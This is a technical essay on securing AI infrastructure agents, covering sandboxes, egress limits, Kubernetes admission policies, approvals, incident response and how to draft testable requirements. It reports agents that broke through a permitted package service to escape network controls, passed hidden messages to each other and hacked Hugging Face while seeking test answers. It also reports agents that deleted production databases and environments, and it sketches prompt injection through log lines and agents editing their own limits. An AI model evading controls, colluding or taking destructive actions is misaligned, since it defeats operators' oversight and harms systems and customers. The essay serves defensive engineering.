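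OpenShell's supervisor and sandbox can run as two containers on one machine, in which case they share a kernel. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues built on OpenShell, removes this weakness by giving each its own hardware-protected virtual machine. The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk. It has only two simulated devices, one for connections and one for files, both served by the supervisor's virtual machine. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it still lacks the real credentials, because they never leave the supervisor's virtual machine.

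Airlock also sends its records to a ledger outside the device. The ledger accepts new entries but never alters old ones, so an intruder can't rewrite the log. A file access goes ahead immediately, but a new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has confirmed its record, which takes 259 milliseconds on average. If an intruder later takes over the supervisor's machine, the record of earlier activity may be missing only the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted requests.

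Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times in each configuration. The mean time per task rose from 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in one virtual machine to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Local work time rose much more, by 33% without the ledger and by 57% in network-heavy tasks, but calls to the model accounted for over 70% of the total. These figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so the researchers imitated the features in software on a small development board. They measured speed and did not report attacks on the design, so the case for its security rests on their analysis.

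That analysis excludes misuse of authorised remote services. Airlock guarantees that the agent contacts only permitted destinations, but not that those destinations are safe. OpenAI learned in July 2026 how much depends on the safety of permitted destinations.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

To test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. Some agents needed to install software, and according to OpenAI's August technical report, they did so through internal package services rather than contacting public registries directly. One of these services, a third-party product called Artifactory, could reach the internet to fetch packages.

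OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly to the public internet, but agents compromised the permitted package service and used its connection instead. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. A team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to unusual activity around the package service, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and tightened access to it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI connected its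 agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the 5 July response did not know how the agents had been communicating or what it meant.

The evaluation was unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and because the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype. Karliner, writing for SC Media, also considers it unrepresentative of ordinary business use. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its consumer product. An operator can therefore expect such behaviour to be much rarer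 in daily work. But an attacker who had hijacked a well-behaved agent could have used the same route out of the network.

### What an allowed service can reach

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over a permitted service may be able to reach whatever that service can reach. An operator who considers only what data could leave through a destination will miss this risk.

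An agent's worst-case reach includes every system it can contact, either directly or through a chain of other systems. If the agent can contact a package service that can contact the whole internet, its worst-case reach is the whole internet, however short its own allowlist is.

For the example agent, this means following each connection behind the gateway. The pull request service can reach the code host, which may start automatic tests of the proposed change. Those tests run code the agent wrote, so the machine that runs them needs its own egress limits. The code host has connections too, so in theory the tracing never ends. An operator can stop at companies that already serve strangers on the open internet, and has to rely on those companies' defences beyond that point.

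GitLab recommends four measures for a permitted service such as a package proxy.

- Limit its own egress to the registries it serves. A mirror with a fixed collection of packages doesn't even need a connection while agents are using it. The example agent's pull request service should be able to contact the code host and nothing else.
- Close its administrative functions to the agent. A program that installs packages only has to download files and has no reason to change settings, manage accounts or renew tokens. Most such programs have no reason to upload files either. OpenAI's agents had used the package service to leave messages for one another, even though they were supposed to work separately.
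- Monitor it. Traffic to a package service is monotonous, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. Long connections, large uploads, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function deserve an alert. Someone also has to have the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
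- Treat it as exposed to the internet, even if it has only an internal address. It needs prompt security updates and strong authentication, and should hold as few secrets as possible. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for its package service, which it removed from new research workloads after the outage.

OpenAI has also added a separate layer of network controls outside the sandbox and prevents agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits. The second layer helps if someone misconfigures the first, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous service that both layers allow. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact.

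### Whether agents need open internet access

An agent without internet access can't read a library's documentation online, look up an unfamiliar error or download a missing tool. *Beam Model Technical Report* accepts that agents need network access to install software and work with other services. Tight restrictions may also encourage bad behaviour. OpenAI found that the models behind the incident increasingly learned to probe their environment during training, especially when expected tools or internet access were missing.

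A blocked agent should have an easy way to stop. In *Permission Denied*, the proxy answers a request for a forbidden site with only an error code, which an agent could mistake for a fault to work around. The example agent's proxy could instead return a message saying that policy forbids the site and that the agent should report what it needs. The agent may ignore this message, so the proxy must still block the site.

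Most needs can also be met without open access. Beam's network sends package requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots, and a shared service logs each request under the sandbox that made it. *Permission Denied* uses a fixed list of 205 domains for every task, adding only access to the agent vendor's own service. A general list like this saves operators from writing one for each coding task, but it gives a hijacked agent 205 places to send data. Operators can store copies of documentation, which is safer than having the proxy fetch pages on demand because requests for stored pages never leave the operator's network. OpenAI now limits its high-risk workloads to a cached internet service, and allows other research workloads to fetch live pages through it only case by case.

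The objection is hardest to answer for an agent that researches questions on the web, since nobody can list the useful sites in advance. One option under the three-property rule is to run such an agent in a separate session, with open network access but no sensitive data and no power to change anything. The example agent could send it questions through the tool gateway and would treat the answers as untrusted input, like the logs. Because the questions would leave the operator's network, the gateway should accept only a few fixed fields. A software version and an error code are often enough to search for a known fault, and neither identifies a customer.

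## Safeguards on changes to infrastructure

An agent with a tight sandbox, no secrets and a short egress allowlist can still do damage with a permission it legitimately holds. For example, an operator might let an agent change how many copies of a web service run, to add capacity when traffic rises. The same permission lets the agent reduce the number to zero and take the service offline. Those controls would not block the request, because it comes from the right account, with a valid token, over an allowed connection.

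Kubernetes checks a request to scale a service in two ways. RBAC determines whether the account may scale the service at all, but, as Narasimha points out, it can't allow scaling while forbidding scaling to zero. An admission policy can, because it is a rule that an infrastructure API uses to accept or reject a change based on what the change contains.

### An admission policy for agents

Narasimha's reference architecture, published in October 2026, includes a complete admission policy for agents. The Kubernetes API server enforces it as follows.

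1. An account asks to change something in the cluster, and the server checks the account's identity and RBAC permissions.
2. The server determines whether the policy applies. It applies when a service account in the namespace `agents` tries to create, update or delete a deployment or a stateful set, which is the equivalent of a deployment for programs that keep data. Requests that only change the number of copies count too.
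3. The server evaluates three rules, which concern protected namespaces, deletion and scaling to zero.
4. If the request breaks a rule, the server rejects it, returns the rule's message and notes the failure in the audit log. It also rejects the request if an error keeps it from evaluating a rule.

The policy still applies if a hijacked agent bypasses the tool gateway and calls the API server with its own service account's token. However, each rule covers fewer cases than its message describes.

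| Message | What the rule checks | What the policy doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may not modify control-plane or agent namespaces | Whether the namespace is `agents` or its name starts with `kube-` | Changes in the gateway's and sandboxes' namespaces, and changes to other kinds of object anywhere |
| Agents may not delete workloads | Whether the operation is a deletion | Deletion of other kinds of workload, of stored data or of a whole namespace |
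| Agents may not scale workloads to zero | Whether the new number of copies is above zero or missing | Replacing the program with one that starts but does nothing |

RBAC can close most of these gaps, but an operator who relies on the messages won't know RBAC is needed. For example, after a request to delete a namespace, Kubernetes removes the namespace's contents using one of its own accounts, so the policy never applies to those deletions. To prevent them, the operator has to withhold permission to delete namespaces.

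The Kubernetes API handles scaling through a separate path, which is easy to leave out of a policy. Red Hat's *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale* describes a limit on the number of copies that had no effect on the scale command. Narasimha's policy names the scaling path explicitly, as Kyverno's *Restrict Scale*, a sample policy for another tool, recommends. The rule accepts a request that doesn't state a number of copies, and Debian's *V1ScaleSpec* lists that field as optional in scaling requests. Some software omits fields whose value is zero, so a request for zero copies might be accepted. The operator should send one and confirm that the server rejects it.

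A larger gap is that the policy as printed doesn't cover the tool servers' service accounts. In Narasimha's architecture, agents can't contact the API server, so tool servers in another namespace do so for them, using these accounts. His description of the architecture calls for policies that match both agents and tools, so this looks like an omission in the listing. An operator who copies the listing has to add the tool servers' accounts. If a tool server impersonates a person, the rules must also cover requests in that person's name.

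A correctly written policy can still have no effect. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the server enforces a policy only if an administrator has also created a binding, which states where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks it. A binding can be set to warn about or record a violation instead of rejecting the request. If a rule contains a misspelt field name, the server issues a warning but keeps the policy. Requests then pass if the policy's failure setting is "Ignore" and fail otherwise. Kubernetes exempts the bindings themselves from admission policies, so RBAC has to prevent agents and their tools from changing them.

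Narasimha's policy lists forbidden changes and allows all others, like a denylist of commands. The example agent's policy can instead reject all edits except those to the restart timestamp, because Kubernetes gives a policy both the existing record and the proposed one to compare.

### The rest of the architecture

The admission policy belongs to the second of seven technical layers in Narasimha's framework:

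1. Identity gives each agent its own account.
2. Authorisation and admission limit what that account may change.
3. Execution isolation contains the code that the agent writes.
4. Network rules limit where data can go.
5. Tool mediation sends every tool call through a gateway that checks its arguments.
6. Data and secrets controls keep credentials and sensitive text away from the model.
7. Runtime detection looks for signs that another layer has failed.

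A governance layer across all seven covers approvals, degrees of autonomy and budgets.

Some layers overlap on purpose. The gateway has information that the API server lacks, such as who started the session, but the API server also receives requests that bypass the gateway. Narasimha analyzes an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a log line to make an agent scale a payment service to zero. He concludes that the attacker would have to defeat three independent controls. Under the policy as printed, the attacker would have to defeat only two, because the request would come from a tool server.

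The gateway's sample policy also blocks actions it should allow. It permits disruptive actions, including restarts, in production namespaces after a person approves them, but no rule permits them anywhere else. It would therefore block the example agent's staging restart, although under Narasimha's own table of autonomy levels such an action should run automatically and notify someone. This error is safe, but it could tempt an engineer to switch the policy off during an outage. Operators need to test that the policy allows permitted requests as well as that it blocks forbidden ones.

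Narasimha evaluates the design with a table of threats and controls and four worked attacks. He reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost, and no attempt to break the design. He proposes experiments, including one that disables the layers above a control to check whether the control alone stops the harm. That experiment would probably have exposed the missing tool accounts.

Admission policies also examine one request at a time, so they can't stop an agent that makes an acceptable change too often. Narasimha's governance layer gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, changes, model use and spending. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, is repeatedly refused, or makes a change that doesn't improve the signal that raised the alert. For the example agent, two restarts that leave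 the error rate unchanged would be a reasonable limit, since a third is unlikely to help.

### One change from pull request to deployment

The example agent sends all its other changes through pull requests. Narasimha recommends this because each change is then reviewed, recorded and can be reverted. For example, if the agent finds that the web service has been running out of memory since its last release, it might open a pull request to raise the memory limit from 1 GiB to 2 GiB.

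1. The agent edits its temporary copy of the configuration. The pull request service checks which files changed and opens the request under the agent's own account.
2. Automatic tests run without production credentials. A separate trusted service asks the API server for a dry run, in which the server checks the change but doesn't apply it, and adds the result to the request.
3. An engineer compares the proposed configuration with the current one. The edit should contain one changed number. If the agent alters the request after approval, the code host must cancel the approval.
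4. The engineer merges the request. A GitOps controller, a program that keeps the cluster in line with the files in a repository, notices the new version and applies it. Narasimha names Argo CD and Flux as examples.
5. The API server checks the controller's permissions and any admission policies that apply to it. The engineer then watches memory use and errors, and can undo the change by restoring the earlier version of the file.

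In step 5, the request comes from the controller's account, and rules that match only agents don't apply, so a merged pull request that reduces the service to zero copies would pass Narasimha's policy. That is partly intended, because people sometimes need to shut a service down, but it leaves the reviewer as the only check on the agent's proposal. Changes that should never happen by this route, such as removing the production database, need a policy that also covers the controller.

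Undoing a change restores the configuration but not necessarily the data. If an edit causes the controller to delete a storage volume, putting the old file back may create a new, empty volume. The dry run should therefore show reviewers which edits would destroy data. Narasimha also concedes that a hijacked agent can propose subtly harmful changes within its scope, and that protecting the system then depends on the quality of the review.

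### Approvals for a single action

A pull request may be too slow for an urgent repair. In Narasimha's design, the gateway can instead hold a tool call until a person approves it. The approver sees who asked, why, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments. If the agent changes even one character of an argument, such as the deployment's name, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. The approval also expires.

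If the gateway checks only the hash and expiry time, the agent can repeat an approved call until the approval expires. An agent approved to add two servers could add twenty by sending the call ten times. The gateway has to mark each approval as used before it sends the call, so that two simultaneous requests can't share it.

The target can also change after approval. If an engineer approves an edit to a deployment and a colleague alters that deployment before the edit is applied, the approved arguments may have a different effect. Including the object's version number in the approval solves this, because the API server can then refuse the edit if the version has changed.

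Approval protects little if people grant it by habit. If an engineer receives 20 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every 50 working days, and in between she learns that "approve" is the right answer. Narasimha acknowledges approval fatigue as a drawback of his design and proposes measuring the number of requests and the waiting time per incident. Those figures would measure the burden, but not whether anyone reads the requests. An operator could test that by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reviewer ought to reject.

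Reducing the number of approval requests should help most. An operator can let a rule approve staging restarts and can block production deletions outright, so that nobody approves a deletion by mistake. The remaining requests should show the command's effect as well as the command itself. In an October 2025 incident described in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), a coding agent deleted every file its user owned. Its permission check did not detect that a short path in the command stood for the user's entire home folder. An approver who read "deletes 40,000 files outside this project" would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

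### Two deletions in production

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. One API call removed the volume and the backups stored on it in nine seconds. The newest usable copy was three months old, so staff rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

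Reports differ on the agent's assigned task. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a task in staging, while Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes routine infrastructure work in which the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Techzine adds that the agent used a token meant for a limited purpose but with broad permissions.

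PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He objected that Railway's API required no confirmation and didn't limit the call to one environment. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes him as saying that Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules had both failed. Both sets of rules were instructions to the model, so neither could have blocked the call. Crane also published the agent's account of its mistakes, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. It wrote this account after the deletion, so the account is weak evidence of the cause.

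A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. A daily backup in a separate account that the agent couldn't reach would have limited PocketOS's loss to at most about a day of data instead of three months. The confirmation Crane wanted would have helped less unless it had to come from someone other than the agent, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can.

The other case happened at Amazon in December 2025. According to Docker, which draws on Financial Times reporting, an AWS engineer asked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. Kiro had the engineer's own permissions, and no rule required a colleague to review its changes. It deleted the production environment to rebuild it, and Cost Explorer was unavailable for 13 hours in one of AWS's mainland China regions.

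Amazon replied that the event was extremely limited, that a misconfigured role had caused it, and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also denied a second AI-related outage that the newspaper had reported. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for production access. Docker sees the new rule as an admission that more than user error was involved, but Docker sells sandboxes for agents and benefits from that interpretation. The disagreement matters little for the choice of safeguard. If the role was too broad for any tool, it was too broad for Kiro, and requiring a second person to approve the deletion could have prevented the outage whichever explanation is right.

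Each API that an agent can use to destroy something needs its own check. A Kubernetes admission policy would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent called Railway's API. If a provider offers no check, the operator has to withhold the credential from the agent or route its calls through a service that refuses deletions.

### What the agent must not control

A safeguard that the agent can switch off protects only against single-step accidents. Four things in particular must be outside the agent's authority.

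**Backups** belong in a separate account that the agent's roles can't access, with a retention lock that prevents anyone from deleting them before a set date. If a backup runs every 6 hours, a deletion can lose up to 6 hours of data. Older copies are necessary because an agent may damage records without anyone noticing, and the next backup will include the damage. The operator also has to test restoring data from the backups. In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 confused production with a test environment and destroyed a database, and backups recovered only part of the data.

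**Deletion protection.** Many cloud services let an operator mark a database so that it can't be deleted through the API until someone removes the mark. Permission to change the database's settings often includes permission to remove the mark, in which case an agent that can change the settings can remove the mark and then delete the database. Some services also keep a deleted resource for a few days before erasing it. Business Today reports that the agent at PocketOS bypassed such a "soft delete" and deleted the data permanently, so an operator has to check that the delay applies to every way of deleting, including direct API calls.

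The cloud provider and the API server should write audit logs directly to an account the agent can't alter. The agent's own runtime log helps explain what the model was doing, but a hijacked agent could falsify it. Narasimha gives each request a trace number that links the original alert, the model calls, the tool calls, any approval and the final change. This matters when several people share an agent, because the API server's log alone may show only that a tool server restarted something. The agent must not have permission to turn logging off. A sudden increase in refused calls should trigger an alert, since it may be the first sign of a planted instruction.

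The agent's own policy includes its roles, admission policies and bindings, gateway rules, budgets and the rules for merging pull requests. Some parts are easy to overlook. On some platforms, an annotation on a Kubernetes service account determines which cloud role a program receives, so an agent that can edit service accounts in its own namespace may be able to obtain a stronger role. Narasimha wants the platform team to own these links between service accounts and cloud roles. If policy files are in a repository, the pull request service's list of permitted files should exclude them.

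The people who maintain backups and policies should do that work from separate accounts, so that an agent started from an administrator's everyday login doesn't also control the backups and policies.

### Response after a boundary fails

Narasimha recommends a rehearsed kill switch, a single action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its containers, cuts off its network and ends its gateway sessions. He argues that revoking the identity is enough, even if the agent's containers keep running, because every change must go through a control that checks the identity. That may not hold for cloud sessions that have already started. The order of the following steps limits what an intruder or a runaway agent can do in the meantime.

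1. **Stop the workload.** The operator cuts off the network and pauses the agent, its sandbox and any tool server it may have taken over. Pausing is better than deleting at this point, because Kubernetes discards a sandbox's temporary files with the sandbox. If the agent was in the middle of a change, an engineer has to check whether it left the system half altered.
2. **Deny sessions already issued.** Disabling a service account doesn't necessarily cancel cloud credentials that a program obtained earlier, and those may last for hours. On AWS, the operator can add an explicit denial to the role for every session that began before a given time. The role's trust policy needs a change as well, or someone who has copied a Kubernetes token could exchange it for a new session.
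3. **Rotate reachable secrets.** The operator replaces every password and key that the agent could have read, whether or not the logs show that it did. This comes after step 2 because a session that is still active could read the replacements. The list should already exist from the review of the agent's permissions, since compiling it during an incident takes time.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Engineers copy the paused machines' disks and, where possible, their memory, together with the logs, the conversation with the model and the policies in force at the time. Some of this can begin during step 1 if another person is available. Nobody should delete the sandbox until the copies exist.
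5. **Restore.** The operator recovers data from a copy made before the first harmful action. The agent's stored memory may need the same treatment, because a planted instruction in its notes could restart the problem. Engineers also have to examine its open pull requests, any scheduled jobs it created and any files it left where other software may run them.

When harm is already under way, responders may block the agent's cloud access before pausing its container. If an agent is deleting databases through a broker, blocking the broker's role takes effect faster than finding and pausing the right container. A rehearsal should therefore measure the time from the alert until the cloud API refuses a test request made with an existing session.

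The agent should stay off until someone has identified the failed control and tested its replacement. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents reached the internet again one day after evaluations resumed. While the example agent is off, engineers can read logs and restart staging themselves, so a few days without it should cause little disruption.

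## How a security practice becomes a testable requirement

"Agents should be sandboxed with least privilege" is sound advice, but two assessors of the same agent could disagree about whether its operator has followed it. One might accept a container with a broad cloud role, while the other insists on a virtual machine and a list of named resources. A standard has to replace the advice with statements that both would judge the same way.

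### Guidance, control, requirement, test and certificate

| Term | Meaning | Example for the agent's network |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Advice that a reader may weigh and reject | "Restrict the agent's outgoing traffic." |
| Control | A safeguard in operation | The proxy and firewall around the agent |
| Requirement | A statement that an assessor can find met or not met | "Every connection to an unlisted destination fails." |
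| Test | An attempt whose result can show that the requirement is not met | The assessor tries to reach an unlisted server from inside the sandbox. |
| Certificate | An assessor's statement that a particular system met a named set of requirements | "On 1 June, version 4 of the agent met the network requirement." |

An operator can have a control, such as a proxy, and still fail the requirement if programs in the sandbox can bypass it. Another operator may meet the requirement without a proxy by cutting off network access entirely. A certificate describes the system on the day of the assessment, so a firewall change the next day can make it wrong.

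Standards bodies define "requirement" differently. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that share drafting rules, define it as objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word more broadly for any obligation or need for protection, and calls the safeguards that satisfy it "controls". ISO and IEC also point out that a standard doesn't itself oblige anyone to follow it. A law or contract can, for example when a customer agrees to buy an agent only if it meets a named standard.

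### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo for writers of internet standards, defines the capitalised words that many technical standards use.

- MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition.
- SHOULD marks a course that a reader may have valid reasons to reject in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the consequences.
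- MAY marks something truly optional.

*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the key words have their RFC 2119 meanings only in capitals, and that a sentence can be binding without the key words. ISO/IEC standards use "shall" for requirements and "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as laws of nature. A reader therefore has to check which convention a standard follows.

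An assessor can hardly fail an operator for ignoring a SHOULD. She can ask for the reasons, but Bradner's definition doesn't require anyone to write them down. A drafter who wants a record has to add a MUST, such as "The operator MUST either end each session within an hour or record why it can't." A drafter can also use MAY to permit something, such as scripts writing to a scratch folder, so that the assessor can't count it as a fault.

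Bradner advises authors to use these words sparingly, where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit harmful behaviour. He also asks authors to explain the security effects of not complying, because most readers lack the experience that led to a rule. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that the cloud metadata service hands out credentials may think a ban on its address is pointless and remove it.

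### The parts of a requirement

The advice about sandboxing and least privilege leaves most of an assessor's questions open.

| Part | What the advice leaves open | What a requirement could state |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whether "agents" includes a chatbot with no tools | Whenever the agent runs code that a model has written |
| Who must meet it | Developer, operator or cloud provider | The operator |
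| Condition | What counts as sandboxed, and how little privilege is "least" | The code can't read the host's files |
| Conformance level | Whether a read-only agent has the same duties as one that can delete databases | All levels |
| Evidence | What the assessor may ask to see | The settings in force and the result of a test |
| Permitted exceptions | Whether anyone may depart from the rule | Read-only copies of files that the operator has listed |

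Some standards leave out who must act. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) removed the responsible party from its control statements so that they would describe outcomes. That works if someone assigns the duties elsewhere. When one company develops an agent, another operates it and a third hosts it, each can easily assume that the duty belongs to one of the others.

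The condition is the hardest part to write. ISO/IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. A drafter can instead leave a blank for each organisation to fill, as NIST does when it requires enough log storage to meet retention rules that the organisation defines. Assessors then judge the completed statement. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) splits such statements into separate findings. For administrator accounts, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may have one, whether only those people have one, and whether they must use ordinary accounts for ordinary work.

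A requirement can be almost meaningless if it lets operators choose a value without limits. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard*, from the software security community OWASP, includes a check that "agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". An operator with a five-year schedule would pass. A drafter can prevent this by setting a maximum interval, such as 24 hours, and letting operators choose any shorter one.

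Evidence also varies in strength. In Ross and Pillitteri, assessors may examine documents and settings, interview people, or test a mechanism. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a teaching text, explains that a policy file proves only that the policy's text exists, while the effective configuration shows what the software accepted. When a forbidden action is attempted and fails, that shows the rule worked under the conditions of the test. The teaching text recommends pairing each forbidden case with a permitted one, since a sandbox that has lost its network connection would also "block" every attack.

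### Five draft requirements for the example agent

The draft requirements below are illustrations, not text from any standard. The operator must meet all of them. "Environment" means the agent's runtime and its script sandbox. Level 1 is for agents that can only read. Level 2 is for agents that can also change something outside production or propose changes to production. Level 3 is for agents that can change production without a person approving each change.

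**Draft 1, permissions (all levels).** While a session is open, the operator MUST ensure that the cloud and Kubernetes APIs refuse every request from the agent, or from a service acting for it, that falls outside a written list naming each resource the agent may change.

- Evidence: the list, the policies in force and the APIs' records of refused requests.
- Exception: a named engineer may widen the list until a stated time.
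- Test: using the account of each service that acts for the agent, the assessor makes one listed request. With the restart service's account, she then tries to restart an unlisted dummy deployment and to change the program that the listed deployment runs. The agent fails if either change succeeds.

**Draft 2: execution (all levels).** Whenever the agent runs code that a model has written, the operator MUST ensure that the code can't read or change files on the host or from another session.

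- Evidence: the sandbox's settings in force.
- Exception: the code may read copies of files that the operator has listed.
- Test: the assessor leaves a dummy file on the host and another in an earlier session, then runs a script that tries to read and alter both. The agent fails if the script reaches either file.

**Draft 3: credentials (all levels).** The operator MUST ensure that code in the agent's environment can't obtain a credential that a cloud, Kubernetes or code-host API accepts.

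- Evidence: the environment's files and variables, and the brokers' settings.
- Exception: none.
- Test: from inside the environment, the assessor searches for credentials, asks the metadata service for one, and presents whatever she finds to the APIs. The agent fails if any API accepts it. A colleague hides a dummy token beforehand, and if the search misses the token, the assessor has to repeat it.

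**Draft 4: network (all levels).** The operator MUST ensure that every connection and name lookup from the agent's environment fails unless a written egress allowlist permits it.

- Evidence: the allowlist, the network rules in force and the records of refused connections.
- Exception: none, since the operator can add a destination to the list after review.
- Test: after confirming that the runtime can reach the model provider, the assessor tries to contact her own server by name, by address and with the proxy settings cleared. She also looks up a name in her own domain. The agent fails if any of this traffic reaches her.

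**Draft 5: infrastructure changes (Levels 2 and 3).** When the agent makes or proposes a change to production, the operator MUST ensure that the change takes effect only after a person has approved that exact change.

- Evidence: the approval records and the cluster's audit log.
- Exception: at Level 3, a person may approve a narrowly defined kind of change in advance.
- Test: the assessor merges one approved, harmless pull request. She approves a second, alters it from the agent's account and tries to merge it. The agent fails if the altered version reaches the cluster.

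Draft 1 loses part of the original advice, because the assessor can confirm that the APIs enforce the list but not that the list grants only what the task needs. A further rule could require the operator to justify every permission that no session has used for 90 days. Some of those permissions will be worth keeping, because the agent may need them during a rare outage.

### Naming a mechanism or an outcome

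ISO/IEC give the example of a table, which a drafter can require to have four wooden legs or to withstand stated loads. A requirement for an agent can likewise specify a mechanism, such as "use a virtual machine", or an outcome, such as "a connection to any unlisted destination fails".

| | "Use a virtual machine" | "A connection to any unlisted destination fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Clear about the type of sandbox, but a virtual machine with an administrator's token inside would pass | Clear about the result, once the drafter has settled whether a name lookup counts as a connection |
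| Durability | Excludes gVisor and anything better that engineers invent later | Still applies after the operator replaces the proxy or the sandbox |
| Ease of audit | An assessor can confirm it from the settings in minutes | An assessor has to try many routes, and the result covers only those she tried |

ISO/IEC prefer requirements that specify outcomes whenever possible, because such requirements leave room for technical development. Bradner similarly warns against imposing a method that systems don't need in order to work together. But ISO/IEC also caution that outcome tests can be long and costly, and that a drafter may forget an important property. Draft 2 omits memory limits, for example, so a sandbox without one would pass.

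Requiring an outcome works badly when there is no practical way to test it. Draft 2's dummy files would reveal a shared folder, but not an undiscovered kernel flaw that lets a script escape. ISO/IEC don't allow a reliability requirement if no known method can verify it in a reasonably short time. In such cases, it is better to name mechanisms, for example "a microVM, a user-space kernel, or another sandbox that the operator shows to be equally strong". The last option follows ISO/IEC's advice to accept any alternative proven equally suitable.

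The payment card industry's data security standard lets organisations meet most requirements either as stated or by satisfying the objective behind them. The second route takes more work. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* explains that the organisation must document its own control, test it, and show in a risk analysis that it protects at least as well as the stated requirement. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization* recommends the stated requirements to newcomers who want more specific direction. A small company running its first infrastructure agent would probably also prefer a requirement that specifies which sandbox to use.

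For the example agent, requirements for permissions, credentials and the network can be worded as outcomes, because an assessor can easily attempt the forbidden action. The requirement for sandbox strength also needs to name a mechanism.

### Levels that follow privileges

Conformance levels let a standard ask more of agents that can do more damage.

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts 1 to 4 |
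| 2 | Level 1, plus draft 5 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus backups that the agent can't delete, a cap on changes per session and a rehearsed way to revoke its access |

The example agent belongs at Level 2. Before letting it restart the production service automatically, its operator would have to meet the additional requirements of Level 3. The level must reflect all the access the agent can obtain, as well as the permissions in its own role. An agent that can edit a deployment pipeline that holds production credentials belongs at Level 3, even if its role is read-only.

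GenSecAI's *Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems*, an early draft, also makes its levels cumulative, but recommends choosing a level based on six risk factors. The example agent's limited write access suggests the middle level, while the customer data in its logs suggests the highest, so the operator has to decide which factor determines the level. Basing the level on privileges leaves less room for argument because an assessor can work them out from policies. However, levels based on write access alone underrate a read-only agent that could leak a customer database. A drafter can treat access to sensitive data as a privilege too, and require more thorough network tests at Level 1 for agents that have it.

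GenSecAI lets a system that falls short of one level claim a lower one. If levels were based on privileges, an operator could then advertise "Level 1" for an agent that can delete production databases. The claim would be true, since the agent meets drafts 1 to 4, but a customer would take it to mean the agent is read-only. The operator should have to meet the level that matches the agent's privileges, or remove privileges until a lower level fits.

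### Four hard cases

An agent that can edit its own sandbox configuration could pass every test, then open its network and restore the old settings before the next assessment. Draft 2 protects files on the host, but the settings may be in a repository or behind an API. The operator therefore also needs to require that neither the agent nor a service acting for it can change a setting, list or policy on which a requirement depends. The assessor can test this by trying to add a destination to the allowlist with the agent's own accounts. An exception for reviewed pull requests would be unsafe, because a bad edit to the web service that a reviewer misses harms that service, but a missed edit to the sandbox may also let the agent escape its other limits.

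**An agent that starts other agents** needs broader requirements than the drafts, which cover only one agent's environment. The example agent could pass while a child agent runs in a new sandbox with an open network. The requirements should cover every agent it starts, directly or through another, and no child should have a permission or network destination that its parent lacks. Limits have to apply to the whole group, because ten children allowed two restarts each could otherwise restart a deployment twenty times. The assessor can have the agent start a child, then repeat the tests from inside the child.

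This rule would stop the example agent from starting a research agent with open internet access. The operator can still run the research agent as a separate service behind the tool gateway, where the example agent can't start it or choose its instructions.

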